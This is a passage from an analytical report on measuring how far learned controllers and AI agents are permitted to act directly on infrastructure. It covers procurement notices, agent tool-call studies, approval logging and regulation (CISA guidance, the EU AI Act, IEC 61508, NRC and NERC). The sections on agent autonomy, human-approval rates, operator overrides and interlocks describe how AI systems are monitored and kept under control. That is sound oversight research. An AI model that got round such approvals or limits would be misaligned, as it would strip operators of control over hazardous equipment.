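| Unclear | Some action, but no statement of who or what takes it | "automatic response", "intelligent control" |

A coder first sets aside notices for software that only follows fixed rules. In the remaining notices, the coder should look for the step between the model's output and the equipment, and choose "unclear" if the buyer does not describe it. A request for write access is not enough to code a notice as closed-loop, because a system in which an operator approves the model's output with one click also needs write access. The phrase "closed loop" is not enough either, because it has several meanings.

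Some notices are easy to code. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Machine Learning Inflow Forecasts* (2025) concerns a contract that the bureau's Upper Colorado office awarded in May 2025. The word "Forecasts" in the title suggests that the system provides information. In September, *Reclamation taps AI in bid to improve water forecasts* (Yachnin, 2025) reported a $680,000 contract with Upstream Tech for a pilot on western reservoirs. The two records may describe the same work, so a coder should check before counting both.

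The history of this pilot also shows how long an advisory project can take. Before 2024, Reclamation and its partners compared ten-day river forecasts every day for a year. Upstream Tech's forecast was the best across locations and measures, and the bureau planned to evaluate it further. After a competition, an inventory entry and a contract, Reclamation was testing a better forecast, and staff still made the decisions about each reservoir.

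Maintenance software can be harder to classify. In *USBR Seeking*, the technology-scouting firm yet2 says Reclamation wants software for its hydropower plants that detects signs of failure and can "trigger preventative action when anomalies occur". That action might be a work order for a technician or a command that stops a turbine, so without more detail the right code is "unclear". The request is also an early search for technology and not a tender, so it should be counted separately. The Department of the Interior's *Predictive Maintenance Analytics Development* (2026), a later contract notice for work on detecting faults in hydroelectric equipment, fits the information code better.

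*How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) reports that the FAA's Strategic Management of Airspace Routing Trajectories (SMART) project aims to ease the burden on controllers and, according to one participant, does not focus on "safety critical functions". AccuWeather names Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence as bidders. The project's most likely code is advice, although its name suggests control. The participant's remark does not settle the code, because a system could act alone on a function that nobody considers safety-critical.

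Two people should code the same notices separately, since much depends on judgement. Simple agreement can flatter them when one code is rare. Suppose each reader marks 20 per cent of the notices as closed-loop and the two agree on 90 per cent of all notices. They would agree on 68 per cent by chance alone (0.2² + 0.8²). A common correction is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

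Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.69, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. That would be reasonable agreement, but the readers should discuss the notices they disagreed on, because those are likely to include many of the borderline cases between advice and control.

### Correcting a keyword count

A keyword search makes two kinds of error. It finds notices that are irrelevant, and it misses relevant ones with unexpected wording. The correction needs an estimate of both:

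estimated total = matching notices × share that are relevant ÷ share of all relevant notices that the search finds

In an illustrative example, a search returns 200 notices, and careful reading shows that 40 of them ask for closed-loop control by a learned system. If the search finds half of all such notices, the estimated total is 40 ÷ 0.50, or 80. The raw count of 200 is two and a half times this estimate, and the 40 confirmed notices are half of it.

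To estimate the share of relevant notices that the search finds, someone has to read notices that did not match. Suppose the database contains 4,000 other notices for control equipment. A researcher reads a random 400 and finds four relevant ones, or 1 per cent. That implies the search missed about 40 relevant notices among the 4,000. Adding the 40 it found gives a total of 80. Because the sample contained only four relevant notices, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the missed notices runs from roughly 11 to 102, so the total could be from about 50 to 140.

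A difference between two years could easily fall within that range. Vocabulary can also change while purchases stay the same. In October 2026, the Department of Transportation's list of common commercial uses was titled *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), although the laws and orders behind it refer to artificial intelligence. The Department of Energy's *What is Super Intelligence?* also uses "SI" for models previously called AI. The Department of Transportation's main inventory (2022), last modified in February 2026, still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title.

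A search for "AI" alone would miss notices with the new wording. If the true number of cases stayed at 80 but the share found by the search fell from 50 to 40 per cent, confirmed cases would drop from 40 to 32, which would look like a 20 per cent fall in demand. The safest approach is to search for the equipment and the type of connection as well as the current term, and to repeat the check on unmatched notices every year.

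Even a complete count of tenders measures only what buyers intend to do. Buyers cancel projects, split one system among several contracts or buy one licence for many sites. They also change their minds about how much authority a system should have, as the owner of the W. A. Parish power station did, and a buyer who asks for closed-loop control might never switch it on.

### What operators are asked

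A survey can reach private plants that never publish a tender or appear in a government register, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. An operator could answer yes to "Do you use AI in operations?" because it uses demand forecasts, camera inspections or chatbots that search manuals. A better question about direct control would be "In the past 30 days, has a machine-learning system changed a setpoint or actuator without a person approving each change? If so, for what share of operating hours?"

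Consider 100 plants of equal size. Sixty use AI somewhere in operations, and 15 of those let a learned system change setpoints without approval. The 15 keep it in closed-loop mode for an average of 60 per cent of their operating hours:

100 × 0.15 × 0.60 = 9 plant-equivalents

A report could truthfully put AI use at 60 per cent while the authority share would be at most 9 per cent. That share would be lower still if the software controlled only part of each plant. Survey questions that count plans for the next few years as well as current use would widen the gap further.

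Each existing survey provides only part of the data needed. Average autonomy scores do not measure how many plants have learned controllers, and Shell's running-time figures are mostly for controllers with linear models. EPRI's study of American power stations came closest to providing all the data, but it is more than twenty years old.

EPRI's result is still a reason not to read too much into the federal records. EPRI found many boilers under closed-loop control when a search of government documents for advanced AI might have turned up very little. The utilities had a practical reason to let the software act and did not need to announce it in a public register. A survey of refineries or private waterworks today might also find more direct control than the inventories and tenders suggest.

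Survey results also depend on who answers. The SANS Institute, a security-training company, regularly surveys people who protect industrial control systems, with sponsorship from security suppliers. Security staff may know whether a model has permission to write to the control network, but control-room operators are more likely to know whether anyone leaves the model on. If a survey puts both questions to one person at each site, one of the answers may be a guess.

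Companies that have adopted learned control may also be more willing to reply. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plants have closed-loop learned control. If half of those 50 answer a survey but only a fifth of the other 950 do, the replies will come from 25 plants with such control and 190 without it. The share among respondents would be 11.6 per cent, more than twice the true 5 per cent. Following up a random sample of the plants that did not answer would help to correct this.

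### Timing and missing systems

Tenders, inventories and surveys cover different stages of a system's life. They are best used together to follow the same site over time, because a rise in tenders one year and a rise in reported use the next may come from entirely different plants.

| Record | Usual timing | What it can establish | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tender | Before use, often by months or years | That a buyer wanted write access | Cancelled projects, private purchases, later changes in authority |
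| Federal inventory | Before use for systems in development; up to a year or more after for others | That an agency has or plans a learned system | Approval of each action, hours of use, exempt agencies |
| Survey | During or after use | Closed-loop operation and time in service, if the questions ask for them | Plants that do not reply, and errors of memory |

In both the federal records and the notices, most of the identifiable systems in public infrastructure forecast, diagnose or advise. The two sources are not fully independent, because Reclamation's river forecasts appear in both. Surveys do not yet provide a comparable recent figure for closed-loop operation, so there is not enough evidence to claim that all three sources agree.

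Ownership explains many of the gaps. Google's cooling plants and the Yokkaichi column are private, so they do not belong in a federal inventory or need a public tender. Tennessee's transport department runs the learned speed limits on Interstate 24, and a state's system does not count as a federal agency's use even if a federal grant helped pay for it. Basic and applied research is also generally exempt, which could exclude trials like those on the DIII-D tokamak and the PUR-1 reactor. The inventory could therefore list everything its rules require and still omit nearly every well-documented case of direct control in the United States.

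Security rules keep other systems out of the registers. OMB excludes national security systems and lets agencies withhold details that the law protects from disclosure. It does not accept embarrassment, inefficiency or purely internal use as reasons for secrecy, and an agency that withholds one detail should still publish the rest. But an owner has a legitimate reason not to announce which pumps or gates accept commands from a remote model, and that information is needed to set the closed-loop flag. Agencies could publish totals without naming the sites. When they waive safeguards for withheld uses, they already have to report how many such uses there are and how many requirements they have waived for each.

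## Records of what general-purpose AI agents do

Logs of AI agents can show directly what a learned system does once it is running, which tenders and public inventories seldom do. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that acts through software tools, and each use of a tool (a tool call) can be logged and counted. Two large studies from early 2026 measured what agents can do and how closely people supervise them. Most of the activity in these studies was in software development, so they are only indirect evidence about power stations and waterworks.

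### Tools that read and tools that act

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, counted the tools that developers had published for agents. Most large agent developers support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to other software, introduced in November 2024. A developer packages one or more tools in a small program called an MCP server. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery and found 19,388 genuine servers containing 177,436 tools.

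A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the tools by their direct effect:

- **Perception** tools read data, for instance from a database or a sensor.
- **Reasoning** tools plan or calculate.
- **Action** tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone.

For a water tank, reading the level would be perception, calculating a new valve position would be reasoning, and moving the valve would be action. These categories describe what a tool does, whether or not an operator must approve it, so they don't separate advisory mode from closed-loop mode. A tool that moves a valve only after an operator's click is still an action tool. Stein treats autonomy separately, as a matter of how someone has configured the agent.

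Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning checked the labels, each sorting 100 items without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on 81 per cent of the direct-effect labels, with a kappa of 0.7, and on 78 per cent of the labels for the kind of work each server supports, with a kappa of only 0.32. The split between reading and acting is therefore more reliable than the counts by industry.

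Stein estimated use from monthly downloads in two standard package libraries, which covered 3,854 of the servers. Action tools rose from 27 per cent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. They made up only 36 per cent of published tools, so the rise reflects which tools people chose to install. Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

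Each download is one installation, which may be followed by no calls or by millions. The figures also omit cached copies and servers that run remotely. Stein had to assume that each installation used every tool on the server once. A server with two reading tools and eight action tools would therefore count as 80 per cent action, even if agents only used it to read. In one of the two libraries, 13 servers accounted for 79 per cent of downloads, so a single popular browser tool could shift the total. Stein cautions that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

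The study measures stakes using O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. The model matched each tool to a work task, and through that task to an occupation. A government survey had asked people in each occupation how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Stein called an occupation high-stakes if it scored above 75 out of 100. Most action tools matched medium-stakes jobs such as computer systems administration, though finance had unusually many high-stakes ones.

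The score is based on the occupation rather than the action, so a tool that edits a reactor operator's shift rota could score as high as one that moves a control rod. Stein notes that tools for high-stakes occupations typically support the less serious parts of the job, such as processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions.

### How many tools reach physical equipment

Stein's categories do include physical action, with robot arms and laboratory tools as examples. Two of the work categories come closest to the plants and networks of interest here. "Industrial and agricultural processes" contains 59 servers with 664 tools, and "energy sources and power systems" contains 19 servers with 199 tools:

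(664 + 199) ÷ 177,434 classified tools ≈ 0.5 per cent

Each category also has less than 1 per cent of downloads. Not all of the 863 tools control equipment, since either category could include tools that look up electricity prices or crop data. If the overall share of action tools, 36 per cent, applied to them, about 310 could change something, though some might write only to a simulator or a maintenance schedule.

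The count could also be too low. Companies have little reason to publish a tool that connects to their own control system. A general-purpose tool that clicks a mouse could operate a control-room screen, and Stein's method would probably classify it as software. The 0.5 per cent figure therefore measures what developers publish, and is weak evidence of how many plants have connected an agent to their equipment.

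### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the interface through which customers' programs use its Claude models. Claude read each call in context and scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that an error would have no consequences, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. A high autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be acting independently of explicit instructions. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

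Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. About 73 per cent of calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. In one of the riskier groups, agents moved containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories. This group averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy. Anthropic could not tell whether actions like these were real or simulated.

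Anthropic treats the 73 per cent figure as an upper bound because a check by hand found that Claude's labels sometimes indicated human involvement where there was none. But the figure might also miss human review that customers carry out in systems Anthropic cannot see. It can't be used to separate advisory from closed-loop systems, because "in the loop" does not mean that someone approved the call beforehand.

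Anthropic studied supervision using complete sessions from Claude Code, its programming agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong.

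That is plausible, but other explanations fit too. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may have changed the setting because they disliked it. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. People who trusted the agent from the start may also be more likely to reach 750 sessions, in which case the difference would partly reflect who kept using the agent.

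Turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic thinks this suggests that people were giving the agent less freedom than it could already handle. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

Anthropic acknowledges that the data cover only one company's models, that the API sample shows each call in isolation, and that agents making many small calls count for more than agents making a few large ones. The published groups also leave out tasks that only a few customers perform. If three electricity companies had agents writing setpoints, the results might not include their calls.

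Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. Among active users of Codex or ChatGPT in the most recent four weeks, fewer than 1 per cent of those with personal accounts had used Codex, compared with 17.3 per cent of those with organisational accounts and nearly all OpenAI staff. Johnston and colleagues argue that differences this large depend on factors such as access to files, staff skills and ways of reviewing the work, as well as the model.

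### Agents in operational technology

In *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), Robert M. Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, reported "serious conversations, and some early deployments" of agents that make decisions in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. He is well placed to know because Dragos monitors industrial networks, though it also sells the monitoring he recommends. He names no operators. "Make decisions" could mean that an agent proposes a battery schedule or that it sends the schedule to the battery itself.

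Later product launches don't settle whether agents advise staff or control equipment directly. In June, Willis (2026) reported in *Global debut* that the energy company Sigenergy had launched an "all-domain" energy agent, a description that could fit either role. In September, Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* described four agents that detect production problems early and help staff resolve them, which sounds advisory.

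Agents can also affect a plant through the code they write. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an assistant for programming the small computers that run local control loops. Its access to tools increases in steps from chat to deployment, and an engineer controls every step that has real-world effects. Once installed, the code runs as ordinary automation, so the agent never has direct control of the equipment.

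The most detailed accounts from named operators come from large research machines. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) reports connecting a language-model agent to the live control system of the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California that produces X-rays for more than 40 experimental stations. A user asked it in plain language to move a set of adjustable magnets through their recent range and back while measuring the beam. The agent found the right control channels, wrote the script and ran it. Preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours.

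Hellert and colleagues call this autonomous, but an operator had to approve all write access to the control system. Each magnet's sweep had 30 points in each direction, so a single approved script could make about 60 changes per magnet. The operator therefore supervised the agent less closely than if they had approved every change, but the agent had no standing permission to act.

The Advanced Photon Source, a similar machine near Chicago, uses agents at several instruments. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends building physical limits into the agent's tools, because the agent cannot be relied on to respect those limits. It also recommends a cap on how fast an agent can send commands, an immediate operator override and an option to require approval for anything that changes an instrument's state.

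In August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, which gives agents a common set of "read" and "write" commands for laboratory and factory devices. QuEra, a quantum-computing company, used it to give an agent control of parts of a laser system. The agent developed a controller that restores the laser to its required frequency 99.3 per cent of the time without human help.

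By 2026, agents could send commands to real equipment at several named organisations, all of them laboratories or technology companies. No electricity, water or transport operator appears to have published a comparable account of a language-model agent allowed to control its equipment.

### Whether plants will follow software

One reason to expect plants to follow is that connections are getting easier to build. Anthropic says its hardware standard cuts the work of integrating devices from weeks or months to hours or minutes. AI also helps write the connectors. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6 per cent of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62 per cent in February 2026. But an easily built connection doesn't mean that an agent will be allowed to use it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed the evidence up to August 2026 and found that agents'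 growing ability to act was much better documented than their ability to recover from errors or to have their work independently checked.

Growing trust is another reason. The habits of Claude Code users resemble those of the operators at Yokkaichi, who reviewed the controller's advice for six months before it moved the valves itself. However, a programmer can test an agent's code before release and restore the old version if it fails. Anthropic warns that trust may grow more slowly in fields where checking the work takes more effort. Watching an agent and interrupting it is also riskier with physical equipment, because the interruption comes after the actuator has moved. A tank that overflows 15 minutes after a wrong command would overflow well before a 45-minute turn ended.

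Network isolation and the slowness of language models are weaker obstacles to agents controlling equipment than they look. Many control networks have no direct connection to the internet, where most large models run, but models can also run locally. The Advanced Light Source can run them on a computer inside the control-room network, and Du and colleagues recommend models that the institution hosts itself. *Towards Agentic AI on Particle Accelerators* (2024) pointed out that speed limits the use of a language model inside a control loop. But an agent can write a fast script and leave it to run, which is how Anthropic's standard handles devices that are too quick for the model.

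The harm that errors can cause is a much better reason for doubt. At the Advanced Light Source, any interruption to the beam wastes at least 30 minutes and affects dozens of experiments, and the operators there continued to require approval for every write. An error at a chemical plant could do far more damage. Agents also make mistakes about physical things that would be obvious to people. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to explain to Claude that errors in a protein test came from foam in the samples, not a software bug.

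The growth in action tools also came largely from browser and computer-use tools, which have no close equivalent in the control of a boiler or a pump. The shift in software is therefore weak evidence that plants will move in the same direction, and almost no evidence of how fast. Agents seem more likely to spread in plants first by reading data, writing control code and carrying out procedures that a person has approved.

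### A log for industrial control

Measuring the shift in plants would require a record like Anthropic's, but of commands to equipment. Du and colleagues recommend keeping a searchable log of every tool call, with its inputs and result. At an industrial site, the best place to log is where commands enter the control system, because an agent's own log might show only one call that starts a script, even if the script then changes a setpoint thousands of times. The table sketches what such a log could contain for the water tank.

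| Field | Example entry | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Model and version, or a script and the agent that wrote it | Whether a learned system issued the command |
| Request | Raise the level setpoint from 3.0 to 3.4 metres | The size of the change |
| Approval | Shown to the operator at 10:02:05, approved at 10:02:06 | Advisory or closed-loop mode, and the time available for checking |
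| Scope of approval | This change only | Whether one click covered many changes |
| Automatic checks | Fixed limit reduced the request to 3.3 metres | How often the operating envelope restrains the system |
| Result | Controller confirms 3.3 metres; level readings for the next hour | What happened, independently of the agent's own report |
| Intervention | None | Overrides and interlock trips |
| Mode | Closed loop from 11:00 to 16:30 | Time in service |

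The approval times matter because a count of approvals alone can overstate how much human review took place. Suppose a learned system makes 1,000 changes in a month and operators approve 730 of them beforehand. The site could report a human in the loop for 73 per cent of changes. If the operators approved 500 of those within two seconds of seeing them, they spent longer on only 230, or 23 per cent of all changes. Two seconds may be enough for a familiar adjustment, so any cut-off for counting an approval as a review would have to vary with the task.

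Counting changes also gives a one-centimetre move the same weight as a one-metre move, which inflates the totals for systems that make many small adjustments. The mode entries avoid this problem because they give the hours in closed loop, which the authority-share formula needs.

The log should also include requests that the checks rejected and periods when the system was on but sent nothing. Otherwise it would not show that an agent failed to act while the tank ran dry. Lee warns that many organisations already monitor their control networks too poorly to find the cause of a failure, and that AI will make causes harder to find. Sensor readings and commands would need timestamps from the same clock, so that an investigator could tell whether the agent caused a fall in the tank's level or was responding to it.

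## Laws, safety standards and licences as evidence of permitted authority

Laws, standards and licences set out what a learned system may do to a plant, whereas a log of commands would record what it did. These documents are usually public and dated. For example, a regulator's first licence for a learned system to run equipment in closed loop would date a change in permitted authority more precisely than any supplier's list. But few rules mention such control explicitly. Most affect it indirectly, by specifying who must be in charge, what separate protection a plant needs and what evidence its owner must keep.

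### What the cyber agencies advise

Nine agencies in seven countries, led by CISA and its Australian counterpart, issued guidance on AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025. The guidance gives examples of established and potential uses at each layer of the Purdue model. The table's last column is an inference from those descriptions.

| Layer | Examples of AI use | Could the model act on the process? |
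|---|---|---|
| Level 0: sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models or reveal large deviations | No |
| Level 1: local controllers | Small pre-trained models for spotting anomalies, balancing loads or keeping a known safe state | Possibly |
| Level 2: local supervision | Detecting early signs of faults and alerting operators | Only through an operator |
| Level 3: site-wide supervision | Predicting maintenance needs and recommending actions | Only through an operator |
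| Levels 4 and 5: business networks | Language models and agents for office workflows; threat detection | Not directly |

Nearly all the examples are advisory. The list omits models that write setpoints for a whole unit, although American power stations were running such models in the 1990s. It therefore shows what the agencies consider typical, but is poor evidence of what plants do.

The agencies advise owners to "limit active control" of equipment by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the system's response. They also urge caution with AI that directly influences control, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The guidance does not forbid such control, and it sets no maximum for the number of setpoints or the width of the operating envelope. Where AI changes the control logic itself, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or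 a second set of sensors to trigger human intervention. For the water tank, the model might have to stop and call an operator whenever two level gauges disagreed by more than 10 centimetres.

The advice is stricter for language models, which "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, partly because they can invent plausible but false data. This does not rule out a language model that adjusts a setpoint within safe bounds, though the general advice on active control would still apply.

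Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and the owner should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be to trigger the switch. Google and ENEOS both kept such a fallback. Keeping one means maintaining a second controller that rarely runs. Manual operation is the less dependable fallback because, as the agencies warn, operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

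The advice on networks may restrict closed-loop control more than the advice on human approval does. The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access back in. An advisory model can work this way because an operator relays its answer to the control network. A model that writes setpoints needs its own access, so the owner would have to run it inside the control network or build a narrow, guarded connection into it.

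Some new devices come with AI built in, and the agencies want purchase contracts to let the operator switch those features off. Without such a clause, a plant could give a learned system some authority just by replacing an old controller.

The document imposes no requirements and describes every action under it as voluntary. BP and several security companies contributed to it, which suggests that the advice is at least practicable for large firms, but their involvement does not show how many follow it.

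### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding and classes some AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk. In the version adopted in 2024, this category includes systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants are not on that list, although product-safety law could bring some of their equipment under the Act.

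The Act's coverage depends largely on its definition of "safety component", which includes components that perform a safety function and those whose failure endangers people or property. A learned system that doses chlorine seems to meet the second test, because a bad dose could make people ill. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as protective systems that are "not necessary in order for the system to function", such as monitors of water pressure. A waterworks cannot function without dosing, so its owner could argue that the dosing controller is not a safety component. If authorities accept that argument, the Act would cover a learned system that monitors water pressure but not one that controls dosing.

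The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but does not generally require a person to approve each action. Providers must design these systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. The measures depend on the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. For some uses of remote biometric identification, the Act also requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The legislators could have required prior approval for water and electricity too, but did not. A model that writes setpoints while a trained operator watches could therefore comply.

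Providers of critical-infrastructure systems generally assess their own compliance, without an outside body. They must enter these systems in national registers, and the Act gives the public no right to see the entries. Most other high-risk systems of this type go into an EU database that is largely open to the public. Operators must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. These logs might be enough to calculate time in service, but only the authorities could ask for them.

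These duties do not yet apply. Euronews (2025) reported in November 2025 that the European Commission wanted to postpone them, and itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* lists critical infrastructure among the areas covered by the political agreement of 7 May 2026. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

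| Type of high-risk system | Date in the 2024 Act | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems embedded in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. This gives owners a reason to install early. If retraining counted as a significant change, however, a system retrained to suit its plant would come under the rules sooner than one that nobody updates.

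The registers will also start almost empty. Suppose a country has 40 such systems in December 2027 and their providers register 10 a year, perhaps as each undergoes a major redesign. The register would grow from zero to 40 entries in four years without any new system entering service. Anyone using it to measure the spread of learned control would need to know when each system entered service, as well as when it was registered.

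### Why safety standards fit learned systems badly

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety functions, such as a cut-off that closes the inlet when a tank is about to overflow. It grades them by how rarely they fail dangerously. For a function that seldom has to act, safety integrity level (SIL) 2 means failing fewer than 1 in 100 of the times it is needed, and SIL 3 means fewer than 1 in 1,000.

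Engineers can estimate hardware failures from each part's record. Software does not wear out, so the standard relies instead on a process in which engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code, test the software and assess the effect of every later change.

Several steps of that process do not work for a neural network. Some of its requirements exist only as training data, which may omit a dangerous case nobody thought of. A reviewer cannot trace a requirement to particular weights. Engineers commonly check that tests have run every line of ordinary software, but this reveals little about a network because the same few lines handle every input. Retraining can change all the weights, so engineers cannot confine their new tests to one altered part. The 2010 edition of the standard also lists AI as "not recommended" for correcting faults at SIL 2 and above.

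Testing can't easily fill the gap. By the rule of three, which also applies to short trials, it takes about 3,000 occasions without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a function fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000. For a cut-off that acts once a year, that would take 3,000 years. A simulator could produce 3,000 overfilling tanks in an afternoon, but the result would be only as good as its model of how tanks overfill.

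Standards bodies have nevertheless not ruled out AI in safety functions. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class. The second needs extra methods to show that it has the right properties, and no adequate methods are known for the third. A small, fixed model with few inputs is much more likely to fall into the first or second class than a large language model.

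TR 5469 can't be used to decide whether a particular product is acceptable because, as the certification company Nemko Digital points out, it offers guidance and contains no mandatory requirements. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, is still being developed. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* keeps the same three uses of AI, and BSI also describes general guidance on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. On 11 April 2026, ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of the third part, which gives worked examples.

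### Keeping the learned controller outside

Most plants leave the safety function to a conventional interlock and keep the learned controller out of it, so that engineers can certify the interlock by established methods and need not prove much about the neural network. The controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili both work under this arrangement.

The arrangement allows a learned system a great deal of authority, but it rests on an assumption about how often the interlock has to act:

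overflows per year = dangerous excursions per year × chance that the interlock fails

Suppose a conventional controller lets the tank approach overflow once in ten years, and the interlock fails on 1 occasion in 100. The expected rate is 0.1 × 0.01, or one overflow in 1,000 years. If a learned controller saved energy but let the tank approach overflow once a year, the expected rate would rise tenfold, to one overflow in 100 years, even though the interlock and its certificate were unchanged.

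Under IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process plants, an owner may not assume that an ordinary control system causes dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless the system itself meets the safety standard. A learned controller could still fail more often than that. In Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant, language models caused an interlock trip that the basic loops would have avoided. TR 5469 has a category for AI that is outside a safety function but can affect it indirectly, and a controller that causes extra interlock trips fits this category well.

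The interlock must also be independent of the controller. If both rely on the same level gauge and it sticks at 3 metres, the learned controller may keep filling the tank without triggering the interlock.

### Nuclear reactors in the United States

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, concluded in October 2024 that its regulations and guides were "generally sufficient" for AI, though some areas might need clarification. It had reviewed the regulations and more than 500 guides. Its website still gave that position in November 2026. The agency now calls AI "super intelligence" because of an executive order of 29 September, according to its *Super Intelligence* page.

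"Generally sufficient" means that an applicant can use the existing procedures, not that the agency has approved a learned controller for a power reactor. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), agency data scientist Matt Dennis called the rules "fairly flexible", while the agency was looking at more specific requirements. The review found possible gaps in the guides on safety-related software, training and human factors, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Some guides on radiation safety imply that only certified professionals may do certain tasks, which would limit AI to helping them.

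The rules on reactor control rest on a similar assumption. Under a conventional power-reactor licence, only licensed operators may manipulate the controls that directly affect the reactor's power. This requirement regulates people, and reactors have long used some automatic control under an operator's supervision. The requirement does not specify when a learned controller needs closer supervision than a conventional one.

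A proposed rule for very small reactors, known as Part 57, would change the operator's role much more. It could let one licensed operator oversee a whole fleet, according to Power Magazine. Pillsbury (2026) reports that the NRC published the proposed rule on 1 May 2026, and that it supports autonomous operation and is meant to allow licensing within 6 to 12 months. The NRC asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation by 15 June (Beveridge & Diamond, *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, 2026).

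Part 57 was apparently still a proposal in late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (Hale, 2026) described a different rule, on the use of government test data, as the first major change to reactor rules completed under the executive order to speed up licensing. Another new framework, Part 53, has been in force since 29 April 2026 and supports reactor operators who hold a general licence, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), an industry body.

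Neither framework is evidence of learned control on its own, because a microreactor might run for months on fixed logic and passive cooling, with no trained model. But fleet supervision would remove the person most likely to approve each change, so a learned controller in such a reactor would probably have to work in closed loop.

Stephen Saunders, writing in Fierce Network, has long argued that the NRC was wrong to treat AI as ordinary software. He now sees its research on adaptive systems as a sign that it has partly changed its mind, but fears that a proposed budget cut of about 8 per cent and the loss of nearly 200 posts would leave it too weak to refuse an application. Fewer staff might equally slow approvals, because someone has to review an unfamiliar safety case before the agency can accept it.

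### The North American grid

NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and the federal energy regulator FERC approves those that apply in the United States. The cybersecurity standards "do not specify a technology or method", according to a FERC filing. A post on Energy Central says that the standards do not address AI, but that utilities are still not free to use it wherever they like.

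The restriction comes from what the software could affect, because the standards apply to any computer system whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A model that sends commands to a large power station would easily meet that test, so its owner would have to control access to it, manage changes and secure the hardware. Those duties are harder to meet when the model runs on a supplier's cloud servers. NERC is exploring a parallel, more flexible set of standards for cloud and third-party systems, according to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026). Adopting them could remove a practical obstacle to closed-loop control, even if they don't mention AI.

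NERC also requires the main grid operators to staff their real-time desks with certified people. Conventional software sends power stations new output targets every few seconds, and the requirement has never meant that a person approves each one. Replacing that software with a learned system would raise questions about evidence and security, but it would not remove a decision that operators now make by hand.

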